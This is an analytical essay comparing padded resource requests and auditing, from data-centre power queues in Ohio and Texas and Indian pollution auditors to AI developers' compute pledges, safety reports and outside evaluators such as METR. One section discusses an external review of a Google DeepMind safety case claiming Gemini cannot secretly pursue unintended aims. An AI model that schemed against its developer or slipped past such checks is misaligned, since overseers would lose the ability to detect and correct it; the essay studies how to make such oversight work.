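Meters record a data centre's electricity use in standard units, so outsiders can eventually compare how much a company asked for with how much it used. They can seldom check a safety report this way, because companies can disagree about what counts as a safety incident. If AI developers behave as managers do with budgets, we would expect them to ask for more than they need, and to exaggerate more when they risk little by asking.

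| What they need | Who asks | Who decides | What asking costs | Can outsiders check the need later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Mostly property and cloud companies | Utilities and grid operators, under state rules | From almost nothing to years of minimum bills | Yes, from the meter |
| Money and computing capacity | The developer | Investors and suppliers | Little for a forecast, a great deal for a binding contract | Partly, from the accounts |
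| Computing power for safety research | A team inside the developer | The developer's leadership | Little | Only if the company opens its records |

### One data centre in four queues

A company that wants to connect a large data centre to the grid has to ask the local utility, which studies whether its power lines can carry the extra load. This can take years, and the company doesn't know in advance which utility will be quickest. Suppose it wants one 500-megawatt data centre, and each utility has a 25 percent chance of connecting it within three years. Asking four utilities raises the chance that at least one will do so to 68 percent. The utilities together receive requests for 2,000 megawatts, but the company will build only at the first site that gets power and drop the other requests.

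The company gave each of the four utilities a true figure, because it would have used 500 megawatts at whichever site it chose. The total is still misleading, and if utilities build for it, other customers may have to pay for power lines that nobody uses. Some requests are also speculative, because a property company may secure land and a place in the queue before it has found a tenant.

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly used data centres that other companies build and run, so an inflated queue of power requests is weak evidence that the laboratories exaggerate their own needs. If a laboratory invites three builders to bid for one contract, each may request the power before anyone knows who will win, which inflates the queue without the laboratory asking a utility for anything. Google and Meta, however, both file requests for data centres and develop AI models.

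### When asking became expensive in Ohio

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had so many requests that it stopped accepting new ones from data centres in March 2023, Utility Dive reported. Data centres in central Ohio used about 600 megawatts in 2024. According to POWER Magazine, the utility had also received "inquiries and preliminary requests" from more than 50 customers for over 30,000 megawatts. That is roughly three times New York City's peak demand.

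In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio to write separate contract terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025). Applicants had 45 days to pay for a formal study or lose their place. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* reports that those that stayed then had to sign a 12-year contract, provide collateral, and accept a penalty of three years' payments for leaving early.

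| When | What applicants had done | Total demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new terms | Made an inquiry or preliminary request | More than 30 gigawatts |
| September 2025 | Paid a non-refundable study fee | 13.0 gigawatts |
| February 2026 | Signed a contract | 5.6 gigawatts |

AEP, the utility's parent company, put the original queue at 38 gigawatts in *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025). Demand therefore fell by 57 or 66 percent at the first step, depending on the starting figure, and then by another 57 percent at the second. A utility executive said in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) that the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers".

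Some real projects probably left too. On November 7, 2025, AEP Ohio (2025) wrote to the remaining applicants that it could not serve any of them until about the end of 2031, because the region first needed a new high-voltage line. For a third of the demand, it estimated 2033. A company that really wanted power in 2028 had good reason to go elsewhere. The letter may explain much of the second fall but not the first, because it came two months after the fee deadline. By that deadline, however, some applicants had been waiting for more than two years and may already have built in another state. Applicants also knew what kind of contract they would have to sign, so the fee alone didn't cause the first fall.

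The utility may have exaggerated too. AEP Ohio is also an agent, because the regional grid operator, PJM, relies on its forecasts, and utilities generally earn more when they build more. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports that critics argue its original figures were inflated. If they are right, part of the fall from 30 gigawatts reflects the utility's padding rather than the applicants'. Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* reports that, after the first fall, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association said AEP Ohio was still overstating demand by at least 3.3 gigawatts. Manufacturers want lower grid costs, so they aren't neutral. But AEP's September forecast had included 11.1 gigawatts from the new applicants, about twice what they signed for five months later.

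Ohio's new terms make large exaggerations expensive, but they still allow some padding at almost no cost. Customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they contract for, so AEP took 85 percent of 13.0 gigawatts to arrive at 11.1. A data centre that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 85 doesn't pay for any unused power. If it uses only 50, it pays for 35 megawatts that it doesn't use.

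Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed these terms. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel complains in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the companies' alternative would have shifted more of the cost to the households it represents. The companies' opposition doesn't show that they had padded their requests, because a company that asked for exactly what it expected to use would still prefer a contract it could leave cheaply.

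The fall in Ohio is good evidence that companies ask for more when asking costs little. It can't yet show how far their requests exceed their needs, because the data centres under the new contracts won't draw any power for years.

### Texas and its duplicate requests

Texas has tried to find duplicate requests by making companies disclose them. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires a customer that wants 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The company in the example would have to disclose its other requests if all four were in Texas, but not if the other three were in Ohio. A customer can also withhold or anonymise commercially sensitive details.

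The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) wanted to use such disclosures, along with proof of financial commitment, to keep "phantom" demand out of forecasts. But in September 2026 it dropped a proposed non-refundable fee for requesting a grid connection, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). The fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt data centre, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). The company will instead pay a flat $100,000 to start a study. It can then fall up to two years behind schedule before the utility has to report the unused capacity. When that happens, the company gets back whatever remains of its financial security after paying its bills.

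Texas had a reason to be lenient. According to COMPASS (2025), a summary from the University of Texas, the act requires the commission to support business as well as avoid building power lines that nobody uses. A high fee would deter some good projects, just as headquarters turns down some good projects when it sets a ceiling on requests.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had 474 gigawatts of requests in its queue when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and paused new data centre connections in August 2026. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centres, with about 200 gigawatts of demand (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). Applicants that don't disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). Knowing the owners would help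 auditors find duplicate requests that one company had filed under several names. ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

Texas also has the measurements that Ohio lacks. Data centres with start dates between 2022 and 2024 used 49.8 percent of the power they had requested, according to ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025). Among projects backed only by a letter from a utility officer, 55.4 percent of the load due to start in 2024 was in service by February 2025. ERCOT multiplies the two shares for its forecasts, so it counts a 100-megawatt data centre with only a letter as 27.6 megawatts.

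Some of this shortfall has innocent causes. New large users of power start about 220 days late on average, according to ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025). Data centres also often install their computers in stages, so a measurement soon after opening could miss power that they use later. ERCOT applies the same discount to every data centre, so it underestimates the demand of those that asked for what they needed.

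State lawmakers required the grid operator ERCOT to include utilities' figures for large customers in its preliminary 2026 forecast, and an ERCOT executive told the commission that the operator had concerns about using the result, Utility Dive reported. Peak demand in that forecast reached 368 gigawatts in 2032. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered two ways to correct it. ERCOT could apply the share of past projects that had actually started using power, or count only the projects in a new planning group called Batch Zero. It recommended Batch Zero, which admits only projects that have completed certain steps. But ERCOT expected to let an affiliate of the project attest to those steps, according to Utility Dive, so this filter also relies partly on what applicants report about themselves.

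Texas data centres went on to use only a low share of the power they had requested, which is some evidence that they padded their requests. The International Energy Agency found in November 2026 that planned data centres would need more power than some grids can supply, but that alone is not evidence of padding, because a hundred honest companies could together want more power than a grid can carry.

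### Anthropic's $895 billion

Anthropic's filings to sell shares contain several large figures that are easy to confuse. The company planned to spend up to $567 billion on computing and to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In early November it disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, some of which run until 2045. It raised the total to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

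A plan to spend "up to" a certain sum is a forecast of the maximum, and the company can change it. Anthropic made a request when it asked investors for money in its share sale. A binding commitment is money Anthropic owes a supplier even if it turns out not to need the computers. Of the $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion is less binding because contractual conditions or termination rights apply to it, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The other $681.6 billion has no such conditions or rights. Payments are also spread over many years. Of the later total, $70.7 billion is due within 12 months and about half by the end of 2030.

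Padding is a poor explanation for the binding commitments, because Anthropic would have to pay for computers it didn't use, whereas a manager who asks for too much spends headquarters' money. Anthropic doesn't bear the whole cost of a mistake, since its suppliers would also lose money if it failed to pay. But investors can sue over false figures in the filing, and a larger debt makes the company look riskier to them. Anthropic also underestimated its need for computing power in the past, which fits poorly with routine padding.

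Bargaining is more plausible. A company that places a huge order may get a better price or be supplied before its rivals. If so, it would want to be able to cancel part of the order, and the $213.8 billion is the amount most likely to include orders that can be cancelled. The total alone doesn't show which side has the right to cancel.

A company can also order more than it expects to need without trying to mislead anyone. Suppose a developer expects to need 100 units of computing power next year, but its actual need follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Each unit it lacks costs it *S* in lost profit, and each unit it doesn't use costs it *I*. It should order enough that the chance of having all it needs equals

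*S* / (*S* + *I*).

If each missing unit costs the developer $3 million and each idle one costs $1 million, the best order is about 113 units, which has a 75 percent chance of covering what the developer needs. If the developer can cancel unused units for $100,000 each, the best order rises to about 137, which has a 97 percent chance of being enough. The developer has lied only if it tells the supplier that it expects to need all 137.

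This weakens the test in Ohio and Texas as well. Honest companies that are unsure of their needs will also request more when doing so costs little, so their requests can look padded when they aren't. To tell the two apart, a utility would need to know what the company privately expected. It could ask each applicant for both its expected use and the maximum it wants to reserve, then check over many projects whether the expected use is consistently higher than the metered use.

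Anthropic's future accounts will help less than a meter would, because they will show how much it spent but not how much it used the computers it rented. A company that leaves half its rented computers idle has the same bill as one that uses them all.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a four-year project to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the new team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", according to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024). Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

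About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said the company's leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that the team's total never came close to 20 percent. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

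These figures are hard to judge because the promise was vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year. ConductAtlas, which annotates companies' policies, points out that OpenAI also didn't say how it would measure computing power or how anyone could verify the result.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and meant to give the team 20 over four years, or 5 a year. If the company was using 250 units a year by 2024, it could have kept its promise by giving the team 2 percent of that. So the reported 1 to 2 percent does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are stronger evidence, but the team had the usual reasons to ask for more than it needed, and the accounts come from people familiar with the team rather than from company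 records. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to its safety research, not to this one team, which would make it easier to meet.

OpenAI's incentive was the reverse of a manager's. A division head names a higher figure in the hope of receiving more, whereas OpenAI was promising to give up a resource. It named a high figure in the same announcement that invited researchers to apply, so the promise could attract staff and goodwill immediately. The sacrifice came later, whenever the safety team needed chips that could have gone to a product. If nobody can enforce such a promise, a company gains by promising a lot and delivering little, much as the promoter of a bridge gains by understating its cost until the government has approved it.

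If the eight states suing OpenAI make it expensive to break such promises, developers could still disclose what they have already used. OpenAI did so for its new monitoring system in August 2026, but it gave the figure as a share of the activity being monitored, so readers can't compare it with the 2023 pledge.

### Charging for unused power

A data centre that uses too little power still pays AEP Ohio a minimum bill, so the utility doesn't have to decide whether the customer lied. The contract works because both sides agree on what a megawatt is, the meter records every hour of use, and the customer has provided collateral. An AI company could make a safety pledge almost as easy to check by promising a fixed number of chip-hours for safety work each year and letting an outsider see its usage records.

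Neither method would work for an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer says its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the true chance is 1 in 100. There would still be a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe in ten years, so a regulator that waited for the outcome would probably have nothing to charge the developer for. If a catastrophe did happen, a minimum bill would not remedy the harm.

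## Outside audits and rules that reward accurate reports

No instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is, so a regulator that doubts a developer's figures has to send someone to check them. That person may also have a reason to report what the developer wants, especially if the developer hired them. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a field trial with polluting factories in India.

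### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures what the factory releases into the air and water, and sends the results to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

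*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that had to be audited in two regions. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest.

| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
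| Assignment | The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random | Plants shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Payment | A central fund paid a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year | Plants paying for a good result, and auditors skipping measurements to save money |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning | Auditors inventing figures |
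| Accuracy pay (second year only) | The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Auditors ignoring the back-checks |

The researchers also sent the colleges to plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73 percent that were just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found that 59 percent of the plants exceeded the limit and only 19 percent were just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

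The four changes together cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting auditors who were more honest.

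Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's response to violations probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in less than 10 percent of cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The size of the average fall is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

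Nobody knows how much each change contributed, since the trial was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began, so the bonus probably made auditors more truthful. Auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check seem to have reported more accurately at plants under the old system, though the evidence is tentative.

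Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If no one did back-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money from a higher fee and go on inventing figures. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business unless auditors were assigned at random. Random assignment, in turn, achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. A government that adopted only the cheapest of the four changes would therefore probably get less than a quarter of the benefit.

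### Paying for an accurate forecast

The auditors in Gujarat earned a bonus for accurately measuring pollution that already existed, but headquarters often wants an accurate forecast. Jensen's straight-line bonus removes the reward for a low forecast, but it doesn't pay extra for an accurate one. In 1971 the Soviet Union introduced a bonus that rewarded accuracy, and Weitzman worked out its logic in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

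The manager earns a rate *b* for every unit in the forecast. Each unit produced beyond the forecast earns a lower rate *a*, and each unit of shortfall costs a higher rate *c*. Leaving out a fixed sum that the forecast doesn't affect, the bonus is

*b* × forecast + *a* × (output − forecast) if output reaches the forecast, and

*b* × forecast − *c* × (forecast − output) if it doesn't.

With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.6, a manager who will produce 100 units does best by saying so.

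| Forecast | Earned on the forecast | Adjustment for the result | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 36 | +2 | 38 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 110 | 44 | −6 | 38 |

A manager who hides ten units earns 0.2 on each of them instead of 0.4. A manager who promises ten units too many earns 0.4 on each but then loses 0.6 on each.

Real managers aren't certain what they will produce. Weitzman shows that a manager who wants the highest average bonus should choose a forecast whose chance of being met is

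(*c* − *b*) / (*c* − *a*).

With the rates above, this is 50 percent. If headquarters raised *c* to 1.0, it would be 75 percent, and the manager would forecast more cautiously. Headquarters can therefore choose how cautious forecasts should be and allow for that when it reads them, though only approximately, because risk-averse managers will forecast lower still.

The formula still leaves some room for gaming. In the Soviet version, planners first set a tentative target, and the enterprise earned the rate *b* only on the part of its forecast above that target. A manager who persuaded the planners to lower the target by ten units would gain 4. The ratchet effect also remains, although Weitzman thought it would weaken because the planners intended to fix the rates for five years. He called the scheme clever but wanted to see how it worked in practice before judging it.

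These rules require an outcome that someone can measure later. Weitzman suggested using the formula for government contracts in which the firm knows the likely cost better than the government does, since the final bill shows how accurate the firm's estimate was. A utility could use a version of the formula to find out how much power a data centre's operator really expects to use. An AI developer could forecast its next model's score on a test that an outside team will run.

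The formula fails for rare catastrophes because the rates above reward forecasting the median outcome. A developer would do best to forecast no catastrophe whether the yearly risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

Other formulas reward an honest probability, but only weakly when the event is rare. For example, a state could count a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0, square the difference between that number and the developer's stated probability, and charge the developer $1 billion times the result. The table shows what a developer would pay if it privately believed that the risk was 1 in 100.

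| Stated risk | Charge in a quiet year | Charge in a year with a catastrophe | Average charge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $980 million | $9.90 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $999.8 million | $10.00 million |

Honesty would save the developer about $98,000 a year on average, which is trivial next to the cost of delaying a major product. The honest developer would also pay more in 99 years out of 100, and a dishonest one might not survive a catastrophe long enough to pay what it owed. A state would do better to reward accuracy about things that happen often enough to check, such as near misses and the results of tests that others can repeat.

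### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Someone outside the company has to repeat those tests, and AI developers have begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a team from the nonprofit METR the kind of access its employees have. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also supplies their workspace and equipment.

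Three weeks later, METR published two reports on Anthropic that allow a rare comparison between what a developer told the public and what it believed. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets the two versions side by side. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

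This is close to a direct measurement of slack in a safety report, and the slack is small. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubts. A division head who expected $9.9 million and told headquarters "less than $10 million" would also be telling the truth, and headquarters would probably plan for too little. But this is only one figure from the report, and other statements in it could be more or less candid.

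METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But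 METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be especially useful there, but outsiders can't form one without seeing the evidence.

### Who chooses, who pays and who re-checks

Illinois will require every large developer to have an independent audit each year from 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed plan, in which auditors would get secure access to non-public information, examine the whole company as well as its models, and choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

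| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20 percent of readings |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR raises its own money, and Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | Neither has announced a second evaluator to repeat METR's work |
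| Illinois | The developer | The developer | Audits have not begun |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The developer, under rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Open, but the plan calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer | An "auditor of auditors" |

Illinois's arrangement looks more like Gujarat's old system than like the trial, because the developer hires the auditor. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. They think reputation may keep auditors more honest in markets with only a few large audit firms, but say that in the United States this has not been enough without government oversight. Illinois could keep its audits but have the state choose the auditor from an approved list and collect the fee.

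METR depends less on its client's money than a pollution auditor did. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its list of updates. But it depends on Anthropic for access. METR had noticed a similar problem in an earlier project with several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said METR had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should see. According to one commenter on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the project at any time without anyone announcing it.

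The plan by Brundage and colleagues addresses some of these weaknesses. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. A nonprofit whose standards the government approves would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. That power resembles the Gujarat regulator's power to bar dishonest auditors, which did little until someone repeated the measurements. So the nonprofit would probably need to redo some of the tests as well as review the paperwork.

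Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a light audit from a deep one. At the lowest level, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the plan's contributors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI. They may still be right that companies should have to hire outside auditors, but they aren't neutral, because their employers would gain from greater demand for audits.

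Back-checks should be easier to copy than random assignment, which changes little if only three organisations can audit a leading developer. A second team could repeat some of the tests in every system card, with each test having an independent 20 percent chance of selection. If a developer or auditor slanted ten results, the team would have an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. The regulator should pick individual tests rather than whole models. If it picked whole models at the same rate, a developer with four major releases a year would have a 41 percent chance of avoiding any check that year.

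### A safety case without definitions

The colleges in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's work because they measured the same pollutant at the same place with the same equipment. Outside reviewers had a much harder job examining a *safety case* by Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

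Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers had little contact with the company. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they report that they had to settle some basic questions themselves before they could judge the argument:

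- The company didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion in a single incident.
- It didn't specify whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools and safeguards around it.
- It said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- It gave no date or event after which the case would no longer be valid.

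The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model or had written it only as research. They also didn't have the hazard analyses that engineers in other safety-critical industries would normally prepare first. These analyses may exist, since the reviewers saw only what the company had published.

The reviewers also found a weakness in one step of the argument, which assumed that people under a company's normal oversight can't cause severe harm. They pointed to two accidents in which a single faulty software change caused such harm. In 2024, an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Because these were mistakes rather than sabotage, they don't show that Gemini was dangerous, but the assumption needed more support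 than the short paragraph Google DeepMind gave it.

The review is only modest evidence of gaming. Vague terms make a claim easier to defend, but Google DeepMind had no obligation to publish the safety case. The reviewers also praised it for setting out its argument and some possible objections more explicitly than most developers do, and some of the faults they listed were departures from their preferred format. An auditor with legal powers could prevent much of the vagueness by requiring the developer to define its terms before the audit begins.

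### Feeling distrusted

Checks can also make honest people less honest. Abdel-Rahim and colleagues tested this with 150 business students, half of whom requested money for projects whose cost only they knew. In some rounds, the superior received a fairly precise signal of the true cost. A computerized coin flip decided whether this happened in one group, while the superior decided in the other.

| Average honesty score | Without the signal | With the signal |
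|---|---|---|
| Coin flip decided | 20% | 56% |
| Superior decided | 18% | 41% |

Monitoring made requests more honest in both groups, but the gain was about a third smaller when the superior had chosen to monitor. The students took that choice as a sign of distrust. The difference came mostly from students who scored high on a questionnaire about responsibility. Under monitoring, their honesty averaged 63 percent when a coin toss had decided on it and 34 percent when the superior had. They apparently felt less obliged to be honest with someone who didn't trust them. There were only 15 such students in each group, and the evidence that they reacted more strongly than the others is borderline, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

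The safety staff at an AI developer may be people of this kind, and a regulator who treats them as suspects could lose some of their goodwill. This is a reason to check every company by rule instead of picking out those that seem untrustworthy. A law that covers every large developer, with a lottery to decide which tests a second team repeats, resembles the experiment's coin flip more than the superior's choice. Even when the superior chose to monitor, monitoring more than doubled the honesty score, so the experiment is a poor argument for having no checks.

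### Expertise, independence and secrets

Few people know enough to audit a leading AI developer, and many of them know one another. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

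SE Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the details. METR has since publicly questioned whether Anthropic was right about its own threshold, which is some evidence of independence, though weak, because METR agreed with the more important conclusion that the risk was low. The Gujarat results suggest that personal ties may matter less than critics fear, since the same audit firms reported much more truthfully once plants no longer chose and paid them. But they also suggest that good intentions are a poor substitute for changing who can dismiss the auditor.

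A lack of expertise is harder to fix quickly. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations could form consortia or hire subcontractors when no single one has all the skills. But if the work requires people who have recently left an AI company, making them wait a long time before they can audit would increase auditors' independence at the expense of their expertise.

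Giving auditors access to developers' sensitive information also creates another place from which it can be stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organisation with deep access to several developers would be a very attractive target.

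Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices on its equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and by letting only a few people see the most sensitive material. But the developer then controls the building, computers and accounts the audit depends on. A law could forbid developers to cut off that access because of an unwelcome finding. It could also let a regulator read the unredacted report and judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result.
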